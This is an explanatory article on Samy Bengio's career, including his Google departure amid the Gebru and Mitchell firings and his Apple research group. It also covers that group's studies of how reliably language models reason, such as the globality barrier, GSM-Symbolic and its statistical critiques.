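# Samy Bengio and fundamental AI and machine learning research at Apple

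## Bengio's career and the move from Google to Apple

Samy Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who directs research in artificial intelligence and machine learning at Apple. His full title is senior director of AI and machine learning research, and he is also an adjunct professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Harvard University's Kempner Institute still gave the Apple title in May 2026, when it announced Bengio's talk *Reasoning with LLMs* (2026), and no report of a departure had appeared by early December. (Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, is his brother.)

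Apple hired Bengio in May 2021, within a week of his last day at Google. He had spent about 14 years at Google and had managed hundreds of researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team. Both women left in the months before he did, and both said they did not leave willingly. Much of the press attributed his departure to theirs. Some evidence supports that explanation, but less than the headlines imply.

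### Earlier research

Bengio took his doctorate at the Université de Montréal in 1993 with a thesis on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. From 1999 to 2007 he worked at IDIAP, a research institute in Switzerland. EPFL, in its profile *Samy Bengio*, credits him with co-writing Torch at IDIAP. He and two colleagues released Torch, a free software library for machine learning, in 2002. Such libraries supply ready-made parts, so researchers can try a learning method without programming it from scratch. Torch was the forerunner of PyTorch, which Facebook's AI researchers developed and which became one of the two most widely used tools for building neural networks.

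Bengio joined Google in 2007 and was among the first people to work on Google Brain, the company's research group for deep learning (neural networks with many layers). He and his colleagues there built one of the first networks that write captions for photographs. He also helped show that small alterations to an image can fool an image classifier even after someone prints and photographs the image.

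The Google-era paper most relevant to Bengio's later work is *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), which he wrote with Chiyuan Zhang, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals. They replaced the correct labels in the training data of standard image-recognition networks with random ones, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". With no pattern linking pictures to labels, the networks could get the answers right only by memorising them, and they reached zero error on the training images. This contradicted a common explanation of why networks do well on new data, which was that they lack the capacity to memorise their training data. Bengio's more recent interest in reasoning raises a related concern that a model's high score may owe more to familiar patterns than to a general method.

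By the time Apple approached him, Bengio had published around 250 papers. He had also helped run NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, as program chair in 2017 and general chair in 2018.

### The exits of Gebru and Mitchell

Mitchell, who had come from Microsoft, founded Google's Ethical AI team in 2017. Gebru, a computer scientist known for showing that some facial recognition products did worse on people with darker skin, joined as co-lead in September 2018. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Bengio and Jeff Dean, then head of Google Brain, went to a dinner in December 2017 held by Black in AI, a group Gebru had co-founded, where Dean pitched her on joining Google.

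The two women were at odds with management well before the public break. They complained to Dean about harassment and the treatment of women in the research division, and Gebru accompanied some women to meetings with Dean and Bengio. A Google spokesman told Bloomberg that the company investigates any allegations and that many of the accounts were inaccurate.

A dispute over a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, ended Gebru's time at Google. The paper was about the risks of large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors warned, among other things, that such models take in prejudiced writing from the internet and may reproduce it. They referred throughout to BERT, a Google model that helped run the company's search engine. They had already submitted the paper to a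 conference when Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, met Gebru by video shortly before Thanksgiving 2020 and told her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names.

Gebru refused by email. She set out conditions and wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would settle on a last day. On December 2 Kacholia replied that Google could not meet them and accepted her resignation, effective immediately. In an email to staff that VentureBeat quoted, Dean wrote, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google". Gebru says that she never offered her resignation and that Google fired her.

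The two sides agree on most of the sequence. By Dean's own account, Gebru had written that she would "work on an end date", which means her departure was still to be arranged. Google, not Gebru, decided that she would leave immediately. Whether to call this a firing or a resignation depends on how one reads a conditional offer to leave.

They also disagreed about the paper itself. Dean wrote that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out too much relevant research, as Fortune (2020) reported. According to NDTV, he said it omitted findings on reducing models' environmental impact by making them more efficient, and recent work on mitigating bias. He also objected that the researchers had not given Google the usual time to review it. The co-authors answered that they had shown it to others at Google and to outside experts, and several researchers told Bloomberg that the company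 enforced its review deadline unevenly.

Bengio, who was Gebru's manager, said on Facebook that December that Google had not consulted him, according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*. Input, a technology news site, quoted him as saying he was "stunned by what just happened to Timnit Gebru" and stood by the rest of his team. The Daily Dot reported that he called himself a strong supporter of her scientific work in the same statement. This was unusually open disagreement with an employer for a senior manager still in the job.

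In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its computer network. On February 18 it announced that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would take charge of the Ethical AI team and other groups working on fairness. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the reorganization as an attempt to steady those groups after months of chaos. Kacholia and Bengio both lost oversight of these researchers. Croak told staff that Google wanted managers who could give the area their full attention, and that it had been only a small part of what Bengio supported. The team's size fits her explanation, since it had about a dozen members and Bengio managed hundreds of people. But Bengio had also publicly defended the team's leaders, and an outsider cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

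Google dismissed Mitchell the next day. In this case everyone agrees that it was a firing, but the grounds are disputed. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports Google's statement that an investigation had found Mitchell broke the code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had said that she lost access after using automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. She described her conduct as an attempt to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending her past correspondence with Gebru about discrimination to a personal account. In both versions Mitchell collected internal material, but they differ on what it was and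 whether her purpose excused it. The claim about business documents comes only from Google.

### Resignation and hiring

Bengio announced his resignation by email on April 6, 2021, and gave April 28 as his last day. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), working from a copy of the email, reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that it did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the disagreements behind their exits. Bengio wrote that he was leaving to pursue "other exciting opportunities" and that it was hard to leave the team. He also wrote that he had learned how difficult and important it is to organise a large group of researchers to promote ambitious long-term research, rigor, diversity and inclusion. Some colleagues may have read that last phrase as a comment on the preceding four months. He did not answer requests for comment from Reuters.

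Republic World's *Apple hires former Google AI scientist Samy Bengio* (2021) said Bengio had resigned "in protest", and the headline of Cult of Mac's *Apple snaps up AI expert who left Google over ethics row* gave the row as his reason. The best evidence for a connection comes from people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters anonymously that the firings had influenced his decision. His Facebook post and the loss of the ethics team make that believable, but being influenced by the firings is not the same as resigning in protest, and Bengio is not on record as claiming either. His stated reason was probably also true, given how soon the next job followed.

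On Monday, May 3, five days after Bengio's last day at Google, Apple said that it had hired him. In *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings*, Dave and Nellis reported for Reuters that two people familiar with the matter expected him to lead a new AI research unit under John Giannandrea, Apple's senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy, who had come from Google in 2018. Apple declined to comment on the role, and Bengio did not respond. Apple also declined to specify the job to Bloomberg for *Apple Hires Scientist Bengio, Who Left Google in Wake of AI Woes* (2021), so reports of the new unit relied at the time on two unnamed people.

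Some accounts of this period wrongly say that Bengio ran Google Brain. The biography *Samy Bengio* on the website of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, describes him as "heading the Google Brain team", while EPFL's almost identical biography says he headed part of it. EPFL's wording is correct, because Dean was head of the group in 2017 and Bengio managed a large share of its researchers.

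The other mistake is to describe him as an ethics specialist. 9to5Mac's *Apple hires former Google Brain scientist to lead new AI research unit* said he had led Google's AI ethics group until the month before his hiring. Gebru and Mitchell led that group. Bengio managed them, along with many people who worked on other things, and he had lost that responsibility in February. His own research was in machine learning, covering speech, images, text and the theory of how networks learn. The mistake is understandable, since he had publicly defended the team and Andrew Ng, an early member of Google Brain, praised him for advancing both AI technology and ethics. But it misrepresents why Apple would want him and what he went there to do.

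### Basic concepts

Much of Bengio's recent work concerns language models and assumes familiarity with a few terms. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again. Most large language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer uses an operation called attention to weigh the earlier tokens against one another, which lets a word near the start of a passage affect a prediction near its end.

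Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a talk by the Apple researchers Mirzadeh and Farajtabar, gives GSM8K, a set of several thousand school-level arithmetic word problems, as a popular example. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes the test problems, a model may reproduce an answer from its training data. This problem, called data contamination, inflates benchmark scores.

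A language model can answer a problem at once or write out intermediate steps first. Asked how many eggs remain from three boxes of twelve after someone breaks five, it might write that three times twelve is 36 and that 36 minus five is 31, then answer 31. The written steps are called a chain of thought. They help because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens allows more computation, and because the model can refer back to its earlier results. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the kinds of attempt that end in a correct answer are made more likely.

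## The research group's place in Apple's AI organisation

Bengio leads Apple's Machine Learning Research (MLR) team. Apple publishes no organisation chart, and AppleInsider, a news site about the company, reports that Apple asks employees to obscure which team they belong to. The clearest public evidence about MLR therefore comes from people who work there. For example, Marco Cuturi, a professor of statistics who came to Apple from Google Brain, writes in *Marco Cuturi*, a short account of his career, that he joined Bengio's team in January 2022.

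### What the group does

The team does fundamental research, which aims to explain how learning systems behave and which researchers intend to publish. In a job advertisement for MLR (Apple's *AIML*), Apple seeks people to take on "ambitious curiosity-driven long-term research projects" and publish some of their results. In a fuller notice for the same kind of job (Apple's *AIML*), it lists the problems it has in mind, including training models more efficiently and building models with fast inference (the work a trained model does to produce an answer). Apple is especially interested in models that reason, carry out several tasks, or handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

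The Foundation Models team, by contrast, builds the language models inside Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, so its models have to run on Apple's devices or servers and be ready for a release. In spring 2024 its director was Ruoming Pang, who had led speech recognition research at Google, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hired Dozens of AI Experts From Google*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation. By December 2025 Zhifeng Chen led it, AppleInsider reported.

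MLR has researchers in several cities. Apple has advertised for MLR researchers in Seattle (*AIML*, 2025), Cambridge, Massachusetts (*AIML*, 2026), and Cupertino, California, where it has its headquarters. The job notices are connected to Bengio by the team's name, which matches the one Cuturi gives. Cuturi works in Paris, according to LOGML's *Marco Cuturi*. The Financial Times also found an Apple laboratory in Zurich working on models that combine text and images, but it did not report that the laboratory was under Bengio.

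Apple does not disclose how many people work in MLR. An AppleInsider writer tried to estimate the size of Apple's AI staff by listing the employees named on its research papers, but gave up after about 4 of 96 pages, with nearly 200 names. That count includes every Apple team that publishes, so it does not show the size of Bengio's team.

The same problem affects any list of the group's output. Apple's research website is also called Machine Learning Research, but it carries papers from across the company, not just from Bengio's team. Apart from the papers on reasoning, the safest example of the team's work is in Cuturi's own field, optimal transport, which is the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another, such as moving a pile of sand to fill a hole of a different shape. In machine learning, the effort this rearrangement takes serves as a measure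 of how different two sets of data are. The subject is far removed from products like Siri, which suggests that Apple allows the team considerable freedom.

Apple was once much more closed about its machine learning research. It opened a blog for this work in July 2017, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Launches New Blog to Share Details on Machine Learning Research* (2017). In *All research highlights*, Apple now says it shares "much of" its fundamental research through publications and conferences, and in its job notices it promises to publish "some" results. Apple chooses what to keep internal, so outsiders can judge only the part it releases.

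### The reporting line

When Bengio arrived in 2021, Giannandrea ran most of Apple's AI work. In 2025 Apple broke up that organisation in stages. In March it moved the Siri voice assistant to Mike Rockwell, who had run development of the Vision Pro headset. In April it prepared to move a robotics unit to John Ternus, then the head of hardware, according to Gurman's (2025) Bloomberg report, *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief*. Gurman wrote that Tim Cook, the chief executive at the time, had lost faith in Giannandrea's ability to deliver new products, and that Giannandrea had lost hundreds of engineers that year. Giannandrea kept the research team and the Foundation Models team, and people with knowledge of the robotics move told Gurman that it would give Giannandrea's group more time to work on the underlying technology.

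That arrangement lasted until December 1, when Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire in spring 2026. It had hired Amar Subramanya as vice president of AI, reporting to Craig Federighi, the head of software. Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he became head of engineering for the Gemini assistant, and had moved to Microsoft only that July (Smith, 2025). Apple put him in charge of foundation models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services.

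Research stayed alongside the team that builds Apple's models but moved down a level. It was previously under a senior vice president whose whole job was AI, and is now under a vice president in the software organisation.

No public source shows whether Bengio reports directly to Subramanya. Apple did not name Bengio in the announcement. The natural guess is that he does report directly, because a senior director usually ranks just below a vice president, but there could be someone between them.

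Ternus succeeded Cook as chief executive on September 1, 2026, and soon began to reorganise the company. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Apple’s new CEO cuts managers and budgets, Bloomberg reports* that Ternus wanted to remove layers of middle management, had reduced some of the budget increases planned for 2027 and was holding headcount flat. One purpose was to narrow the gap between engineers and top executives, according to *Apple CEO John Ternus Eyes Engineering-led Overhaul* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story.

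Federighi was still responsible for AI in November. Rechsteiner (2026) wrote in *Bericht*, a Swiss summary of Gurman's reporting, that Ternus had told Federighi in a private meeting to speed up the software plans, and was frustrated that Apple did not treat AI as urgently as its competitors did. Gurman also described Federighi as an AI sceptic who plans 12 to 18 months ahead, while the hardware divisions look several years ahead. If that is right, his approach is an awkward fit for a team Apple set up to do long-term research. But no report up to early December 2026 describes Ternus or Federighi changing MLR's remit or moving the team.

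### Departures and job cuts

Apple's AI teams have lost many people since 2025, but the sources do not show that all of them worked under Bengio. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, named four researchers who had left in the preceding weeks: Yinfei Yang, Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang and Zirui Wang. The summary does not identify them as members of Bengio's team. Yang left to start a company, and You and Bailin Wang went to Meta. Stuart Bowers, a senior Siri executive who reported to Rockwell, left for Google DeepMind at about the same time.

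The job cuts of 2026 are also hard to connect to the research group. In August Apple cut more than 200 jobs from its Vision Pro and Siri teams, according to Dent (2026) in *Apple reportedly cut more than 200 jobs across Vision Pro and Siri*. Pavithran, in *Major shift towards AI*, reported that AI teams were affected too. In late September Constantin mentioned small cuts in "AI software", which could include research, though nobody has reported that it did. In November Levytam (2026), in *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*, reported that recent Siri layoffs had affected people who maintained older systems, not those building the new assistant.

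AppleInsider argued in December 2025 that the press had made too much of the departures. About a dozen notable people had left in a year, many of the senior ones after six years or more, and Apple was still publishing papers. This is a reasonable answer to claims of collapse, but a weaker one to the worry about quality, because a long list of authors does not show whether the people who left were the hardest to replace.

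### Is the research worth it to Apple?

One argument for the group is that it helps Apple hire. Researchers build their careers on published papers, and many good ones will not join a company that keeps their work secret. Apple seems to accept this. It promises publication in its job notices, offers research internships and PhD fellowships, and lists 20 fellows in fields including machine learning theory and health. Cuturi fits the argument, since he came from Google Brain and holds a professorship, which would be hard to combine with secret work. The Financial Times also counted at least 36 specialists whom Apple had hired from Google since 2018. That figure is weaker evidence, because it covers all of Apple's AI hiring, and pay or Giannandrea's own contacts at Google could explain much of it.

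Supporters can also argue that the research feeds later products. Apple wants AI to run on phones, where memory and battery power are scarce, and efficiency is one of MLR's stated interests. Apple's *Faster Retrieval for Better, More Efficient RAG* (2026) shows how abstract work could become useful in products, although Apple credits it only to "researchers from Apple" and it may come from another team. The paper deals with search systems, which turn each document and the user's question into lists of numbers and look for the document whose numbers best match the question's. The score for each match is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Scoring every document is slow when there are millions.

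The usual shortcut is to sort the *n* documents into *k* clusters, compare the question with the centre of each cluster, and search only the closest one. That leaves about *n*/*k* documents to check, or about a thousand if a million documents are sorted into a thousand clusters. But the shortcut fails when the best document lies far from the centre of its own cluster, because the system then searches the wrong cluster. Apple's researchers trained a small neural network on typical questions to predict the best score that any document in each cluster would reach, and used those predictions to choose the cluster. An assistant that searches a user's messages and files could use this method.

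This part of the case only shows how Apple could use the research. AppleInsider, which is generally sympathetic to the company, thought Apple was probably not yet using its published studies directly.

Critics point first to Apple's products. Apple entered generative AI two years after ChatGPT made the technology famous, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025), and its AI team struggled to catch up. Apple then delayed the main improvements to Siri several times. Gurman reported that Robby Walker, who had run Siri under Giannandrea, told staff the situation was "ugly" and "embarrassing", and that some employees mocked the AI and machine learning group as "AI/MLess". According to iClarified's *Apple Held Secret Meeting to Address AI Crisis and Siri Delays [Report]* (2026), it took an internal meeting of executives to make the company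 confront the problem.

The use of Google's technology is probably the critics' best evidence. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) examines the larger of the two language models that Apple runs on its own devices. The model has 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Apple describes it as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Given its research interests, Apple ought to need the least help with making a model run well on a small device, yet it still turned to a rival five years after Bengio arrived.

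All of this counts heavily against Apple's AI organisation as a whole, but less against Bengio's team, which was not responsible for building Siri or training the models in Apple Intelligence. Apple may also have gone to Google for computing power, data or speed rather than ideas, and the phrase "in collaboration" leaves unclear who did what. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a machine learning researcher whose start-up Apple bought in 2016, gave the Financial Times another reason for the slow start. He thought Apple was being cautious because language models give wrong or troubling answers and it "can't release something they can't fully control". If he is right, research into when models fail has some value to Apple even if it never becomes a feature.

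Critics can fairly argue that a research team inside a product company should be judged by how much other teams use its work. There is little public evidence of such use. Open publication very probably helps Apple hire, but none of these sources links a particular Apple product to Bengio's team. This may be partly because Apple keeps some of its research secret.

### What Bengio's name on a paper means

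*GSM-Symbolic*, on arithmetic word problems, and *The Illusion of Thinking*, on puzzles, made Apple's work on reasoning famous. Each paper has six authors, and Bengio is fifth on both. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last has often supervised it. Iman Mirzadeh is first on *GSM-Symbolic*, and Mehrdad Farajtabar is last on both papers. Bengio's position suggests that he was a senior contributor rather than the person who designed and ran the experiments, but author order does not prove who did what.

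Bengio shares responsibility for each paper's claims with five other people, so neither paper is his alone. He directs research at Apple, but that does not make him the author of everything its researchers publish.

The papers are also not Apple's official view of language models. A company can let its researchers publish a result without adopting it as policy. Apple seems to hold a different view, since it kept building language models after both papers came out and worked with Google to get better ones.

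## The group's case that language models reason unreliably

Bengio defined reasoning as "drawing conclusions efficiently by composing learned concepts" in a June 2024 talk, according to a summary by UQAM, a university in Montreal (*Learning to reason is hard*, 2024). For example, someone who can double a number and add two numbers should be able to solve any problem that combines the two, without practising every combination. By this standard, a correct answer to a familiar problem does not show reasoning, so researchers have to change the problem and check whether the model still gets it right.

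Bengio has spoken on this theme for years. In *Can Neural Networks Learn to Reason?*, Bengio (2022) asked how much networks rely on having seen similar examples and how much they find the rule behind them. He presented a test called Pointer Value Retrieval, in which one part of the input gives the location of the answer. In the digits 3 5 8 4 9, for example, the leading 3 could point to the third digit after it, which makes the answer 4. The rule is simple, but networks' success varied widely with the amount of training data, the task's complexity and the network's design.

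In the 2024 talk he turned to length generalization, which means learning a task from short examples and then doing it on longer ones. Later that year Bengio (2024) was an invited speaker at a NeurIPS workshop on mathematical reasoning. At Harvard in May 2026 Bengio paired negative results, on mathematics problems and logic puzzles, with methods for improving how models reason. (The group's best-known puzzle experiments date from 2025.)

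### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied which tasks a transformer can learn when it starts from random settings and sees only examples of the task. They began with chains of implications. If *a* implies *b* and *b* implies *c*, then *a* implies *c*. A graph can represent these chains, with a point for each statement and an arrow for each implication. One statement then implies another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

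A transformer seemed to learn quickly to tell whether two points in a graph were connected. On random graphs with 24 points and 24 arrows, it passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. But further tests suggested it was taking a shortcut, such as guessing "connected" when the two points had many arrows. Abbe and colleagues therefore designed a task with no shortcuts.

In the cycle task, the model receives a list of the edges between 2*n* points and must say whether two of the points are connected. Half the time, the edges form one ring of 2*n* points, and the two points are on opposite sides of it. The other half of the time, the edges form two separate rings of *n* points each, and the two points are on different rings. Every point has the same number of edges in both cases, so counting edges does not help.

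The task is hard because the answer can't be worked out from any small part of the input. Closing one of the smaller rings takes *n* edges, so any *n* − 1 edges form only pieces of chain, which look the same whether there is one ring or two.

The *globality degree* of a task measures this. It is the smallest number of tokens that one must consider together to learn something useful about the answer, given a count of how often each token appears. More exactly, it is the size of the smallest set *S* of positions in an input of length *m* for which

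I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/m^c

for some constant *c*. Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the token counts and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information may shrink as the input grows, but no faster than a fixed power of its length. The cycle task has a globality degree of at least *n*, so it keeps rising as the rings get bigger.

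Abbe and colleagues proved that bound. They also proved that a transformer fails to do even slightly better than guessing on a variant of the task in which the points form either one ring of 3*n* or three rings of *n*. This theorem assumes a transformer of reasonable size with random initial settings and a standard training method.

Their general rule is a conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. The evidence for the original task, with one or two rings, is experimental. Small transformers, with 10 to 85 million parameters, needed steeply more training as *n* rose, and the smallest had not learned the task after 100,000 steps once *n* reached 7.

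The barrier limits what a transformer can learn through training. In principle, a transformer with the right settings and enough room for intermediate steps can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can do in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps.

### Why the kind of scratchpad matters

Theorists call the space for those intermediate steps a scratchpad. Abbe and colleagues proved that giving a model a scratchpad does not solve their ring variant of the problem if training scores only the final answer, and they conjecture that the same is true in general. Roughly, the model writes nothing useful early in training, and no small change to its notes makes the answer more accurate, so training has no signal for improving them.

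The theorem does not cover reasoning models, although their training usually rewards correct final answers. These models have already learned from text that includes worked solutions, so their first attempts are far from random.

A scratchpad helps when the training examples show useful steps. For the cycle task, the model can start at one point and write down each next point until it reaches the other point or returns to the start. Each step depends on few tokens, and transformers learn the task easily this way. However, they may learn the length of the examples along with the method. On graphs of 24 points, a model trained on paths of 6 steps was perfectly accurate at that length but failed on paths of 12.

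An *inductive scratchpad* fixes this by making the model work out each state from only the question and the previous state. In symbols, s[i+1] = g(Q, s[i]), where Q is the question, s[i] is the current state and g is a fixed rule. Abbe and colleagues hid the earlier states from the model's attention and renumbered the token positions so that every step looked alike. The model then had to learn only one rule, which it could repeat as often as necessary.

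With this change, the model could follow longer paths than it had seen in training. Models that had learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of 18 digits, and with a less natural way of writing the problem, they went from 4 digits to 26. In telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones, they went from 30 digits to 50 or 55. But someone has to know beforehand how to break the task into steps. Abbe and colleagues left finding these steps automatically to future work.

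### GSM-Symbolic

The experimental part of the case had a much larger audience. In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems, then tested 25 models on them. Each prompt included eight worked examples before the problem, and the models wrote out their steps.

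Changing only the names in the problems made little difference to average scores. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, and adding clauses that required further calculation lowered them further still. For example, one problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call whose price per minute falls after 10 minutes. A harder version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills.

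The most striking result came from GSM-NoOp, in which each problem contains a clause irrelevant to the answer. One original problem, paraphrased, asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". This doesn't change the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

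The table gives the accuracy of four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The often-quoted accuracy drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and was measured on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when only names and numbers changed. The early reasoning model o1-preview also handled extra clauses well, though irrelevant ones still lowered its accuracy.

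Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead tried to replicate steps from their training data. By their own figures, this describes the small models much better than GPT-4o or o1-preview.

### The statistical objection

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasized how much a model's score varied between sets of 100 problems. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that chance alone would produce such gaps.

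If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem in a set of 100 independent problems, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. Across 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 16 points.

That is an upper estimate, because it treats every problem as equally hard. If a model always solved 85 of the templates and always failed the other 15, it would score exactly 85 every time. Real models fall between these two cases. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, whereas the equal-difficulty calculation gives 4.1. The spread is therefore no larger than expected, but it is above zero, which means the model solved some templates with one set of names and numbers and failed them with another. The spread alone is not enough to determine why.

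The average drop is less certain. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of 25 models separately and found no significant difference between the original and altered problems for 21 of them. Three did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did better. When they compared groups of seven models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

They also pointed out that the new problems could involve harder arithmetic. In one template about toys, the original total was 62, but the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9 points.

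Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to a later version of their paper. They conceded that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. But they rejected treating each answer as a weighted coin toss. They argued that a model that understands a problem should also solve it when the names are changed, and Gemma2-9B often did not. This is a good reply about consistency, since a new name does not make the arithmetic harder, but it does not support the claim that scores fell for all the models.

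They reported that Gemma2-9b-it did 98.9% of its calculations correctly on the original problems and 98.3% on the altered ones. At four calculations per problem, the extra arithmetic errors would account for roughly 2 of the 8 points it lost.

A later reanalysis supports parts of both positions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models with a method that treats the 50 versions of each problem as related. They found a significant change in eight models. They also confirmed that the numbers in the new problems were larger overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was reliance on patterns from training. All 20 models were fairly small, so the reanalysis provides little evidence about the strongest systems.

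### Were the irrelevant clauses really irrelevant?

The statistical objection does not undermine the GSM-NoOp result, because Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse with the added clauses. The more serious objection is that some of the clauses may have been ambiguous. People rarely mention a fact in a word problem unless it matters, so a model might reasonably try to use it.

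*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the replication used a language model to write 945 new ones in the same style. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. A second model checked whether each added clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 problems. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points for each model, too little to distinguish from zero.

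This weakens the original finding considerably, because GPT-4o was one of the models that had done badly in 2024. But the filter may have been too generous to the models, since a language model that judges ambiguity could throw out the very clauses that mislead language models. A second checker often disagreed with the first and kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, though the drop was negligible with either checker.

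Some of the errors in Apple's published examples are also hard to blame on ambiguous wording. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview used last year's prices. Without the full set of problems, nobody outside Apple can tell how many were this clear.

### Teaching models to work with abstractions

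Bengio and his co-authors have also tried to make models more consistent. In *AbstRaL* (2025), Gao, Bosselut, Emmanuel Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained models to find the general form of a problem before dealing with its numbers.

The method has four steps. First, a language model replaces the useful numbers with symbols, so Oliver's 44 and 58 kiwis become in0 and in1. Second, the model under training reasons with the symbols, writing Sunday's kiwis as out0 = 2 × in0 and the total as out1 = in0 + in1 + out0. Third, a simple program extracts these formulas from the text. Fourth, an equation solver puts the numbers back and calculates the answer, 190.

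Imitating worked examples was not enough to teach the second step, because the models often produced formulas that did not match new problems. Gao and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning with two rewards. One is for a correct final answer. The other depends on how close the model's formula is to a reference formula:

reward = maximum × (1 − *d*/*L*)

Here *d* is the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one formula into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer formula. A nearly correct formula therefore gets partial credit.

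They tested the method on models with roughly half a billion to 8 billion parameters. It almost eliminated the performance drop caused by changed numbers and considerably reduced the drop caused by distracting clauses. It also improved results on tasks outside school arithmetic, including problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The equation solver must account for some of this because it prevents calculation errors, but it cannot explain all of it, since the method also beat an approach in which models write a program to do the arithmetic. The gain on distracting clauses is harder to interpret because a much larger model with 70 billion parameters picked out the useful numbers in the first step and may have discarded some of the distractions itself.

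### Tests of consistency in 2026

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes outright failure at a task from performance that looks adequate but changes when the task is varied slightly. GSM-Symbolic is better evidence of this inconsistency than of outright failure, and later benchmarks suggest that the inconsistency persists.

The problem is worse in some languages than in others. *MGSM-Pro*, a paper listed by the Montreal research institute Mila, applies Apple's approach to nine languages. Models performed much worse in many of the languages with little available training text when the numbers in the problems changed.

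The highest-scoring models are not always the most reliable, either. *SO-Arena* (2026) compared 18 models on measures that include whether they give the same answer when a multiple-choice question's options are reordered. Most did, but the two most reliable models overall ranked sixth and eighth for performance.

The most thorough of these tests, from Google, is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which cites GSM-Symbolic among the earlier work on variants. The researchers wrote 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models several times. In one question, the models have to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

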